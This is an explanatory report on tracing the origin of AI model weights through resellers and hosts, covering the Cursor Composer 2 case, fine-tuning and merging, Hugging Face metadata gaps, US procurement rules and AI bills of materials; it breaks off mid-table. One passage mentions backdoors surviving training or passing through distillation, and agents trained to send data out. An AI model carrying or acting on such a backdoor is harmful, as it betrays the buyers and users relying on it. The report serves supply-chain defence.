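# Verifying where AI models and their components come from when they pass through intermediaries

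## How a model's origin gets lost between developer and buyer

The provenance of an AI model is the history of how its weights were produced. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's architecture they determine what it does. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many companies modify one that somebody else trained and sell it under a new name. The weights may pass through several intermediaries before they reach the buyer. An intermediary is anyone who hosts, converts, modifies, integrates or resells a model after its original developer has finished with it. The files don't require any intermediary to record where the weights came from. Buyers may need this information because a model can inherit license terms and security flaws from the models it was built on, and some buyers have to follow rules on foreign models.

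### Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, an AI coding tool from the American company Anysphere, launched its own coding model, Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had started from another firm's model. VentureBeat reported that a developer who posts as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's requests through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and shows what passes between them. One request contained the model's name, `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (The Decoder, 2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. Both accounts could be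 true, but VentureBeat's is more specific.

Cursor confirmed the connection almost immediately. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, wrote that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. He added that Cursor was following the license, according to Dataconomy's copy of the post. Co-founder Aman Sanger said it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to fix that for the next model. In a March 20 statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced in full, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. Moonshot also said that Cursor used the model on the platform of Fireworks AI, which runs models for other firms, under an "authorized commercial partnership". In its own account of the project, Fireworks AI names Kimi as the base model and says it supplied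 the systems for running the model during reinforcement learning, across three or four computer clusters.

Cursor had permission, and Moonshot, which had the most reason to complain, did not complain, so this was undisclosed reuse rather than theft. VentureBeat asked whether Cursor had at first met the attribution terms of Kimi's license, a modified version of the permissive MIT license, and the companies' statements do not address that. Robinson's figure of a quarter measures effort. However much training Cursor added, it started from Moonshot's weights, and a buyer concerned about Moonshot would be asking about that descent.

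The way Composer 2's origin came out should worry that buyer. It was exposed by a model ID, which a hosting firm's customer can usually choose. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote. Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well. With a less revealing ID or a working block, customers would have had no clue to the model's origin. The ID alone proved little, since anyone can put "kimi" in a name, and the question was settled only when Cursor and Moonshot both confirmed the origin.

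Cursor has since been open about which model it builds on. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and says Cursor chose it based on speed, running cost, and internal tests of coding knowledge and of how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, thanked the Kimi team and Fireworks by name. When Composer 2.5 launched in May, Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, could immediately report that it used the same Kimi checkpoint. Six months later the model's origin had become a business problem. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reported that Anysphere had told two US House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

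### What people do to weights, and what happens to the evidence

Developers store a trained model as a handful of files. The largest hold the weights, billions of numbers arranged in tables, with several tables for each layer. A model with 7 billion weights takes up roughly 15 gigabytes. A small configuration file describes the architecture, such as the number and width of the layers. The files usually come with a model card, a page of text in which the publisher describes the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. If someone else builds a new model from a checkpoint, the checkpoint is called the base model, or parent, and the new model is called a derivative.

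Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or tasks. It can change every weight, but usually only slightly, and the tables of weights keep their shape. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing descent, cites earlier research finding that ordinary fine-tuning barely shifts the overall direction of the weights. Continued pretraining, the first stage of Cursor's work on Kimi, uses far more data and moves the weights further, but signs of the parent generally survive that too. Anyone who can get both sets of weights therefore has good evidence to work with. The methods for comparing them, called fingerprints, come later in this report.

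An adapter is a small file of extra numbers trained to work on top of an unchanged base model. It does nothing without the right base, so whoever shares one has to tell users which base to load. This makes the base unusually easy to identify, until someone adds the adapter's numbers to the base model's and saves the result. The merged model looks like any other fine-tuned model and no longer needs a separate base file.

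Merging combines several models by arithmetic, with no training at all. A common recipe takes a base B and two fine-tuned versions of it, W₁ and W₂, and computes

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)

for each table of weights. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.3, every number in the merged model is half W₁, three tenths W₂ and one fifth B. The merged model has several parents, and a record that lists only one of them is incomplete even if it is true. The proportions stay in the numbers, though. For one merge whose maker had published the recipe, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the mixture from samples of the weights to within 0.011 of the stated values.

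Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A 4.4-gigabyte quantized copy of Mistral-7B, a French open-weight model, fails a simple file comparison with the original because the bytes differ, but its weights have nearly the same values. Bin Adil and Aamir measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity to the original was 0.998 for the quantized copy and 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Pruning changes a model more because it deletes weights or whole layers, and an investigator then has to work out which remaining layers correspond to which original ones before comparing anything.

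In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, and need not copy any weights. Comparing the two models' weights will not reveal distillation, however much the new model learned from the teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir exclude distillation from the scope of every verdict their tool gives. A distilled model can also have two origins, if its developer took the starting weights from one company and the training text from another company's model.

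Configuration files often have a field called `_name_or_path`, which can hold the name of the parent model, the one that training started from. The configuration file of Cogito v2.1, a model from the American company Deep Cogito, named its DeepSeek parent. Such fields are useful but weak evidence, partly because anyone with a text editor can delete them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), a study that collected these fields in bulk, treats them only as candidates to check, because people fill them in by hand or their software exports a reference that is meaningful only on their own machine.

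### From developer to reseller

Suppose a developer releases a language model and a hospital ends up using it two years later inside a product for summarizing patient letters.

The developer knows the most about a model's origin, including whether training began from random numbers or somebody else's checkpoint, what data it used, and whether that data included other models' outputs. Little of this reaches the public. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, list their training datasets in the site's metadata. A developer that began from another firm's weights has a reason not to disclose this if investors value it as a company that trains its own models.

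The next place a model's origin can get lost is the hub that hosts it. Hugging Face has a `base_model` field where uploaders can name the parent model, but they can leave it empty, and the site does not verify what they enter. Hugging Face does not seem to want to hide this information, since it once organized volunteers to fill in missing entries. But requiring and verifying the field would slow down uploading, and easy uploading is much of what the site offers.

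Next, a volunteer converts the model so that it runs on a laptop, typically into GGUF, the file format for the programs llama.cpp and Ollama. Conversion changes how the file stores the numbers, and for Llama-family models it also reorders rows in some of the tables, so the new file's checksum will not match the old one's. The volunteer uploads the file under a new name and may leave out the license text and most of the model card, usually because copying them is a chore with no reward and not to deceive anyone.

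A small company now fine-tunes the converted model, or the original, on medical text. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined how documentation changes at this step, using data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Where both parent and child had a model card, the parent's was on average about twice as long. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text. The license had changed in 15% of some 320,000 parent–child pairs, most often from a restrictive commercial license toward a more permissive one. A fine-tuner has stronger motives than a converter to leave out the parent. Doing so makes the fine-tuner look more original, escapes awkward license conditions if nobody checks, and avoids questions about the country the base model came from.

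After that, the hospital's product no longer handles the model's files. A hosting provider loads the weights onto its own machines and sells access through an interface that takes in text and returns text. The customer sees only a model name chosen by the host or its client. Hosts can save money by running a more heavily quantized copy under the same name. They also owe their clients confidentiality. In the Composer 2 case, it was up to Cursor, not Fireworks, to tell Cursor's customers about Kimi.

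The integrator builds the product around that interface, adding instructions, search, a design and a brand. The legal notices mostly disappear at this stage. Permissive licenses let people reuse a model if they pass along the license text and the copyright notice. The notice normally names the original rights holder, so if the integrator kept it, the buyer would also learn something about the model's origin. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined applications whose models came with both documents and found that 5.75% of the applications had kept the model's notice. VentureBeat guessed that Cursor left out its model's origin because a company valued at nearly $30 billion as an AI research firm did not want to look like a wrapper around someone else's model, and that a Chinese base made the subject more sensitive. The Decoder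 also guessed that Cursor wanted to avoid looking like a wrapper. Cursor called the omission a mistake.

Last, a reseller bundles the product with other hospital software. The reseller may not know what the model is, because nobody told it. If it does know, it has a reason not to name its suppliers, because the hospital could then buy from them directly.

The House committees that questioned Anysphere also looked at Airbnb and DoorDash. They concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. In their foreword, the chairmen describe models "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without disclosure of their origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

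### How many models, and how many named parents

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, according to its *Hub documentation*, up from the 1.86 million that Laufer and colleagues counted in 2025. Many are derived from other models, sometimes through many generations. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations when Laufer and colleagues drew its family tree. Eighteen were derived directly from Granite 3.1, and only two of those had derivatives of their own. Some other families ran to nearly 40 generations.

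Derivatives also account for many downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the site's traffic, found that 21% of downloads went to models derived by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to those derived by continued pretraining and 4% to quantized copies. About 7% went to models that had been through two or more rounds of such changes.

*Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (news.baeke.info, 2026), a summary of Hugging Face's analysis of January to August 2026, reports that Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had become the most common base for derivatives, and that Chinese labs released the largest open-weight models in nearly every month. Download counts are a poor measure of market share because they mostly reflect small models. According to the same summary, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads ever made, whereas Kimi K2.5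 has about a trillion weights. Download counts also exclude almost all use through hosting providers, where one download can serve a million users.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues found that 29.6% of the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 had a `base_model` tag, which records a model's parent. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a separate survey in which more than 60% of models had no documented parentage. A model trained from scratch has no parent, and an abandoned experiment may have no description, so missing parentage is not always concealment. The share of derived models that leave out their parent is unknown, because measuring it would require already knowing the parents.

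*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how often a model card still identifies the model's base after its structured metadata is removed. The test covered 2,055 pairs of a derived model and its documented base, nearly all of them fine-tunes, and used a simple program to extract every model name from the remaining text. The correct base was among those names in 54.3% of cases, and it was almost always the first to appear. The base is therefore easy to find when the text mentions it, but the program did not find it in nearly half the cards, even in a sample of documented derivatives. This matters because metadata is the part most likely to be lost when someone copies a model to another site.

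### Carelessness, silence, breach and laundering

Much of this loss is probably accidental. Automatic model card generators, converters and hurried volunteers all leave out information.

Undisclosed reuse occurs when a seller lawfully uses another developer's model without mentioning it. Based on the companies' own accounts, Composer 2 was an example when it launched. This omission may badly mislead customers, even though the original developer may have no complaint.

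Breaching a license is a separate matter from hiding a model's origin, since a company can openly name the parent model and still break its terms. Google's license for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement as well. Yet Laufer and colleagues found that when the license on a Gemma derivative changes, it most often becomes Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions on use. In an earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a license that forbids certain uses. Of 321 applications that use it and declare some license of their own, 314 had dropped StarCoder's category of license. These figures show how license labels change, but whether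 a given change broke the law depends on the wording of the license and on what the application actually distributes.

Laundering here means changing, renaming or rerouting a model with the intent to hide its origin. Jewitt and colleagues use "license laundering" more broadly, for any case in which an asset's legal terms vanish or change on the way downstream, including by accident, so their rates don't measure how often people set out to deceive. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A match between two sets of weights establishes copying, but not the motive. Similarly, a company may block the interception of its traffic for ordinary security reasons and hide a model ID as a side effect.

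An empty parent field on a model page looks the same to a buyer in all of these cases. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool treats a missing tag as missing information, and flags a model only when its publisher has named a parent and the weights strongly contradict that claim.

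## Deciding which kind of origin the purchase has to establish

A hospital that asks where its patient-letter product comes from might want to know which company released the model, which weights that company started from, where the training text came from, or where the servers are. Evidence that answers one of these questions is often irrelevant to the others, so a buyer should decide which it needs answered before paying for any checks.

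### Six kinds of origin

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject into six categories. The paper comes from Cisco, a networking company, and VAIL, a company that identifies models by their behavior.

- Organizational attribution: who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model.
- Weight provenance: the chain of checkpoints, fine-tunes, merges and other changes that produced the weights.
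- Data provenance: where the training and test data came from, and what people did to them along the way.
- Influence of other models in training: which models wrote training examples, labeled data or graded the new model's answers.
- Operational control: who hosts the model, who can update it, and who keeps technical authority over it after the sale.
- Behavior: measurable similarities in how models respond. These are evidence about origin and don't by themselves make two models related.

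NVIDIA, an American company, publishes all the Nemotron models. According to their documentation, some started from NVIDIA's own weights, some from Meta's Llama and some from Alibaba's Qwen. NVIDIA has also used Qwen models to generate training data. One release, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, started from a DeepSeek model that had started from Qwen. AceReason would satisfy a buyer who requires an American publisher, but not one who requires weights that originated with an American company.

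### Which evidence fits which worry

A buyer may worry that its data will reach a foreign company or government, or that somebody abroad will switch the service off. Both risks depend on operational control: who runs the servers, who receives prompts and usage logs, who can push an update, and which governments can give those people orders. The buyer can check these through hosting contracts, network records and ownership filings. The ancestry of the weights hardly matters, because running a copy on the buyer's own machines gives the original developer no connection to them. Chang and colleagues point out that a rule based on the publisher's country is too broad here. An AI agent that can browse the web or run commands is a partial exception, because somebody could have trained it to send data out, and a hosting contract won't reveal that flaw in the weights.

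For inherited flaws such as backdoors, security weaknesses and political slant, the ancestry of the weights matters a great deal, and so do the training data and any models that helped with training. Fine-tuning may not remove these flaws. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately planted backdoors survived further training, and another in which specially built backdoors passed from a teacher model to its student through distillation. A model's ancestry shows only how it could have inherited a flaw, so finding out whether it did requires testing the model itself.

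A buyer concerned about a license breach needs to know the chain of descent, the license of every ancestor, and what the seller actually distributes. The developer's nationality and the servers' location usually make no difference.

Sanctions usually apply to particular people, companies or countries, so the buyer needs the legal identity and ownership of everyone it deals with. The publisher's domicile may itself determine whether sanctions apply. It is harder to judge a supplier whose only connection to a sanctioned company is having once downloaded its weights, because whether sanctions cover that supplier depends on the wording of the rule.

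Industrial policy needs the most care because a government may prefer domestic models for several reasons. If it wants to support local companies, it can check where they are incorporated. If it wants local engineers to learn to train large models, it needs proof that they did not start from someone else's weights, as South Korea required of its national models. If it fears dependence on foreign suppliers, it should ask which upstream models, datasets and licenses the company could not replace.

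### Cisco's definition of descent

Anyone who asks about descent needs a rule for when one model counts as derived from another. Cisco has published such a rule, the Model Provenance Constitution, because reviewers using their own definitions could reach opposite but defensible conclusions about whether two models are related.

Cisco treats two models as related when an unbroken chain of derivation joins their weights, and in no other case. A link in the chain can be any of these:

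- direct descent, where training starts from an already trained checkpoint
- distillation from a teacher model
- a mechanical change such as quantization, pruning, merging or format conversion
- an exact copy, identical byte for byte

Any sequence of such links also counts, so AceReason-Nemotron-7B is linked to Qwen through an intermediate DeepSeek model. Cisco also lists nine ways developers derive models in practice, including adapters, continued pretraining and vocabulary changes.

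Cisco also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count. Two models can share an architecture, a training objective, a random seed or a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for the model) without either one containing the other's weights. Open LLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer as Meta's Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch, so the two are independent. Even Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are independent of each other, despite the family name. Cisco is this strict because a looser definition could extend one model's license to every model of similar design and give auditors too many false alarms.

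Cisco requires one of three kinds of evidence before calling two models related: official documentation in which the releasing organization names the parent and the method; an investigator's verification of the checkpoints by matching file hashes, comparing layers or rerunning the derivation; or a published third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Similar names and architectures are not enough. Chang and colleagues say that statistical similarity between weights, which Cisco's own fingerprinting tool measures, is not enough either. The line between a similarity score and an acceptable layer-by-layer comparison isn't obvious.

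When the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco's default label is "independent". Cisco argues that a wrong accusation does immediate harm, such as a license claim or a security alert, while manual reviews and audits will catch a link that the label missed. That is sensible for a company about to accuse somebody. But for a buyer who has to keep a particular model out, a missed link could mean a breach, and there may be no further review to catch it. On the day Composer 2 launched, the public evidence that it came from Kimi was a model ID, so Cisco's standard would have labeled it "independent" even though it did come from Kimi. For a buyer, the label therefore means only "not shown to be related".

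### Three hard cases

Suppose an American company takes Kimi K2.5, trains it further with reinforcement learning, and runs the result on servers in the United States. The new model descends directly from Kimi under Cisco's rule, however much training the company adds. The publisher and operator are American, the original weights are Chinese, and the training data came from both the American company and Kimi's developer. A buyer worried about data leaving the country can accept this model if the hosting records confirm the seller's account, but a buyer whose rules forbid Chinese-developed weights can't. A buyer worried about backdoors can use the model's origin to decide where to look for them, but still has to test the model.

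Inkling, the first foundation model from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines, is nearly the reverse. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company trained it without starting from another company's AI, but used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase. In Raschka's more exact account, Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens (small pieces of text, images, audio and video), then began post-training by fine-tuning it on synthetic examples from open-weight teachers, including Kimi, and used most of the post-training compute for reinforcement learning. The design also has a Chinese source. According to weijinresearch, in *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*, Inkling uses the mixture-of-experts architecture of DeepSeek-V3, which runs only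 part of the network for each token.

None of this makes Inkling a derivative in Cisco's sense. Shared architecture never counts, and Chang and colleagues explain that training on synthetic data "currently" does not count either, although formal distillation does. That distinction is narrow, since many people would call any training on another model's outputs distillation, and Cisco lists synthetic-data pipelines among the developments that may force it to revise its definition. A buyer who needs weights trained from scratch can accept Inkling based on the company's account. A buyer who worries that Inkling might have picked up Kimi's habits should record Kimi as an influence and test for those habits. The origin of the training data remains vague, because the statement Willison quotes from Thinking Machines mentions only public internet content, public repositories and "certain datasets"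 from third parties.

A merge of an American model and a Chinese one descends from both. Cisco's rule has no minimum share, so a parent that contributed 2% of the mixture counts as much as one that contributed 98%. This works for licensing, where the terms of both parents may apply, but not for anyone who has to write a single country on a form. Customs officers face the same problem with goods assembled from parts made in several countries. Whoever writes a purchasing rule based on nationality has to decide whether any foreign parent disqualifies a model or only a dominant one.

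### The GSA clause

The US government spent much of 2026 trying to write a rule of this kind. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which federal agencies buy from private companies. Its clause 552.239-7001 sets conditions for contractors whose AI handles government data. Much of the clause covers data ownership, incident reports and political bias, but each version has also addressed foreign AI.

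The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned foreign AI outright. Contractors could use only "American AI Systems", which GSA defined as ones "developed and produced in the United States", and the ban covered "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". A model that a foreign company trained in Texas would have met that definition and still fallen under the ban. GSA did not define "component", but if the training examples Kimi wrote for Inkling count as one, the ban covered Inkling. Kramarczyk and Robbins note in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that industry criticized the ban for reaching even open-source data and research. The draft also required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, the AI systems they used, but did not expressly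 require them to disclose the models those systems derived from.

On June 17 GSA replaced the ban with a preference, limited to large language models. Contractors now had to "maximize" their use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists the other criteria. No foreign government could have the power to compel disclosure of government data. No entity under the direction or control of an adversary government, such as China's, could develop or operate the core model, the data storage or the parts that generate output. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source software and published research, were acceptable if they brought no security risk or foreign control.

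An American fine-tune of Kimi would have been hard to classify. An American company operated it and, in a sense, developed it, but Moonshot built the core model, and a base with a trillion weights is hard to call incidental. GSA would also have had to decide whether Moonshot acts under the Chinese government's direction. "Maximize" set no minimum, so a contractor might have used the model anyway after documenting why. The June draft let contractors withhold weights, source code and trade secrets, so GSA could not have insisted on checking the weights itself. Contractors could show compliance by collecting attestations from their suppliers, so the government would often have had only the supplier's word about what a model was built from.

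More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported two opposing complaints about "flowdown", the duty to pass the clause's terms along to other companies in the supply chain. Nvidia objected that the terms would apply to publishers of open models who never receive government data and have no contract through which to accept the terms, which would exclude their models from federal work. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, objected to being responsible for models it does not control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the move to risk-based screening of foreign ownership but called flowdown to open-weight developers unworkable. The trade group ACT (2026) also wanted a risk-based standard for foreign components,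 and an exemption for open-model developers who don't host anything.

GSA announced the final version on September 28, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts. It is a class deviation, a change to purchasing rules that an agency can apply before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) gave October 19 as the date it would become mandatory. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

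Several changes address complaints made over the summer. Nvidia had written that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the terms now flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, also reported that contractors must use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors, whereas the June draft had required due diligence over everyone in the model's supply chain. GSA did not grant the withdrawal Palantir had sought, and the main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

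The GSA's AI contract clause has new rules for open models. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a fully open model's architecture, weights, code and datasets are all available for public inspection, while an open-weight model's weights are public but its training code and data are not. Contractors need not pass down the requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control for a fully open model or for a component that is open-source software. This exemption does not cover open-weight models.

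This is a reasonable standard if the aim is to let outsiders inspect what went into a model. It also makes a model's descent relevant to the rule again. If an American company fine-tuned Kimi and published all its own code and data, the result would still not be fully open, because Moonshot has not published Kimi's training data. The burden will probably fall on companies that host or adapt the model for the government rather than on Moonshot, since a publisher that never handles government data is not a subcontractor under the final definition.

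The exemption covers only what a contractor must pass down to others. GSA's memo RGO-2026-01 is the text to work from for what the contractor itself must do about a foreign base model. Many published summaries describe the March or June drafts, so a contractor who relied on one could prepare for a rule that GSA never adopted. Private buyers may find a different part of the clause more useful. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends copying the clause's combination of advance notice when a model changes, access to the successor, and tests run by the buyer. That would also help a buyer who had checked one base model and did not want the supplier to swap in another.

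### Other rules that depend on origin

Congress has barred the military from using AI from certain named developers. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 applies this ban to DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. DARS's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* also added a subpart headed "Prohibited Sources" to the Pentagon's purchasing rules, and contracting officers must follow the revision that DARS issued in July 2026. A list of names is easy to apply to a product called DeepSeek but harder to apply to Cogito v2.1, the American model whose configuration file listed a DeepSeek model as its parent. Lawyers have to decide whether DeepSeek "developed" such a model, and the question comes up only if somebody has traced the weights.

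The EU AI Act regulates how models are documented rather than which country they come from. As Chang and colleagues note, it requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for the companies that build products on them. That duty, which has applied since August 2025, helps an integrator more than the hospital, which is one step further down the chain and has to get the documents through its contract with the integrator. The European Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which according to Inside Government Contracts would set "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies that sell to the public sector. A buyer would then need evidence about the cloud company as well as the model.

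Some licenses require a product to display its model's origin. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.5, as quoted by users in a forum thread started by nekofneko, requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its interface. The condition also covers derivative works, so fine-tuning the model does not remove it. If the hospital sees no mention of Kimi on the screen, it still cannot rule out that the product uses Kimi, because the seller may earn too little for the condition to apply, may have negotiated other terms with Moonshot, or may be breaking the license.

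## Asking the supplier for a list of components

Once the hospital knows which kind of origin it cares about, it can ask the supplier for a list of the product's components. The software industry already has a document for this, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components in a machine-readable format. Each entry gives a component's name, version and maker, and the other components it depends on, which have their own entries.

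Buyers mostly use SBOMs for security. When somebody finds a flaw in a popular library, a company that holds SBOMs for its software can search them for that library instead of writing to every supplier. In May 2021, US Executive Order 14028 required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to define what an SBOM should contain. That July, NTIA listed seven fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, other identifiers, its dependencies, the SBOM's author, and when the SBOM was written.

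These fields suit software better than models. An SBOM could correctly list the program that runs the hospital's model, and every library that program uses, without mentioning the weights. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, explain that ordinary SBOM standards have no good way to describe datasets, trained models or fine-tuned checkpoints. A model's parent is especially easy to miss, because a fully fine-tuned model runs without its parent's file, and an accurate list of the files in a product may therefore leave the parent out. An SBOM for AI adds entries for models, datasets and their history.

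### What the G7 agencies ask for

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*. It lists 50 elements in seven clusters, and following it is voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group built it on a 2025 outline, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*.

The metadata cluster records who wrote the list, when, with which tool, and whether before or after the software was built. The author of the list is separate from the producer of the component, because a reseller may have to describe somebody else's model. The cluster also has an element for relationships between components, including when one is "largely derived" from another.

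The system cluster covers the product as a whole. Its most useful element for the hospital is data flow, where the supplier describes how data moves between components and names the outside services the product calls. Any hosting provider should be listed here. Another element covers what happens to the data afterwards, such as whether anyone uses it to improve the model.

The models cluster has 13 elements, and four of them matter most for tracing origin:

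- **Parent.** The parent has no element of its own. It belongs under "model description", together with the model's abilities and limitations. The agencies' example covers models used for either fine-tuning or distillation, so a full answer would name teachers as well as parents. But a supplier could fill this element with a paragraph about what the model does well, and a program checking the list might count it as complete.
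- **Producer.** The supplier can name several companies, including those that did the pretraining, post-training or fine-tuning. For Composer 2 that would mean both Moonshot and Cursor.
- **Version.** If the producer gives no version, the author of the list should write that it is unknown.
- **Hash.** A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. Matching hashes show that two files are identical. Different hashes reveal nothing about descent. An integrator that reaches the model only through a host's interface has no file to hash and should write "unknown".

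In the datasets cluster, the supplier lists each dataset's name, identifier, hash, license and sensitivity. Under provenance, the supplier records who created the data, how they collected and labeled it, and, for synthetic data, the methods they used. The supplier should also name any teacher model here, but could write only "generated with a large language model" without saying which one.

The other three clusters have less to do with origin. They are infrastructure (the software and hardware needed to run the system), security properties (protections, certifications and known vulnerabilities) and key performance indicators (measures such as uptime and resistance to manipulation).

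### How the general list differs

On July 29, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies replaced NTIA's list with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The new list applies to all software, including AI, but adds no AI-specific elements and refers readers to the G7 document for those. The G7 agencies describe their elements as an addition to the general ones, so a supplier of an AI product should follow both lists.

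CISA asks for exactly one producer for each component, whereas the G7 agencies allow several. CISA also defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate, which includes an adapter's base model. Composer 2 doesn't need a separate copy of Kimi, so an author could follow CISA's definition without mentioning Kimi. CISA does tell authors to track code copied from another project as a dependency. The same reasoning could cover copied weights, but CISA doesn't apply it to them. It also lets authors leave out files that aren't code, which could include weights.

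In other ways, the update helps buyers learn where components come from. "Producer" replaces "supplier name", which was ambiguous when a distributor was involved. Authors should now list indirect components as well as direct ones and include hashes and licenses. Where information is missing, they should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. This distinction helps the hospital because a supplier who withholds the name of a base model has admitted to knowing it.

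CISA leaves open how SBOMs should work for cloud services, which change so often that issuing a new list for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. This problem is severe for hosted models, since a host can swap the weights without releasing new software.

### Recording descent in CycloneDX and SPDX

Suppliers normally write SBOMs in either CycloneDX or SPDX format. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made version 1.7 a formal standard. Since 2019 the format has had a `pedigree` section, originally for software that someone copied and then changed. CycloneDX's *Pedigree* explains that the section can list a component's `ancestors`, `descendants` and `variants`.

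CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) recommends recording an ancestor for fine-tunes, quantized copies, format conversions, pruned models and adapters. The recommendation doesn't mention merges or distillation. A merged model's parents can all go in `ancestors`, which is a list, but a supplier has to decide whether to record a distilled model's teacher as an ancestor or with the training data.

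The guide also separates a model's manufacturer from its supplier. In its entry for Qwen-7B, Alibaba Cloud is the manufacturer and Hugging Face the supplier, and a commit hash identifies the exact version of the repository. But its example of a derived model, from the company Unsloth, names Meta's Llama 3.2 as the ancestor without giving the ancestor's version. A buyer who wanted to compare the weights would have to guess which revision to download.

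SPDX, which the Linux Foundation hosts, added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in April 2024. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe how the working group considered 103 fields and kept 20 for AI and 18 for datasets. It made only five of the AI fields and six of the dataset fields mandatory, because it wanted fields that real projects could fill in. SPDX gives each component a separate entry and connects the entries with labeled relationships. SPDX's *AI* requires every AI package to have exactly one link to the license its author believes applies. A similar link from one model's entry to another's records descent.

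### A worked example

Suppose the hospital's product is LetterMate, from a company called Northfield. It summarizes patient letters, including scanned ones, so it needs a vision encoder, a smaller model that turns images into numbers the language model can use. Northfield did not train the language model. It trained an adapter for somebody else's, using letters that a third company's model had written. All the names here are invented. An honest list, much shortened, might look like this:

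| Component | Producer | Version and hash | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterMate, the whole product | Northfield | 2.0 | Accepts text and scans, and sends both to Cumulus |
| Tern-8B, language model | Tern Labs | Commit 4c1e, hash a91f… | Trained from scratch, according to Tern Labs; Tern license |
| Letters adapter | Northfield | 2.1, hash 77d0… | Needs Tern-8B; trained on Discharge-120k |
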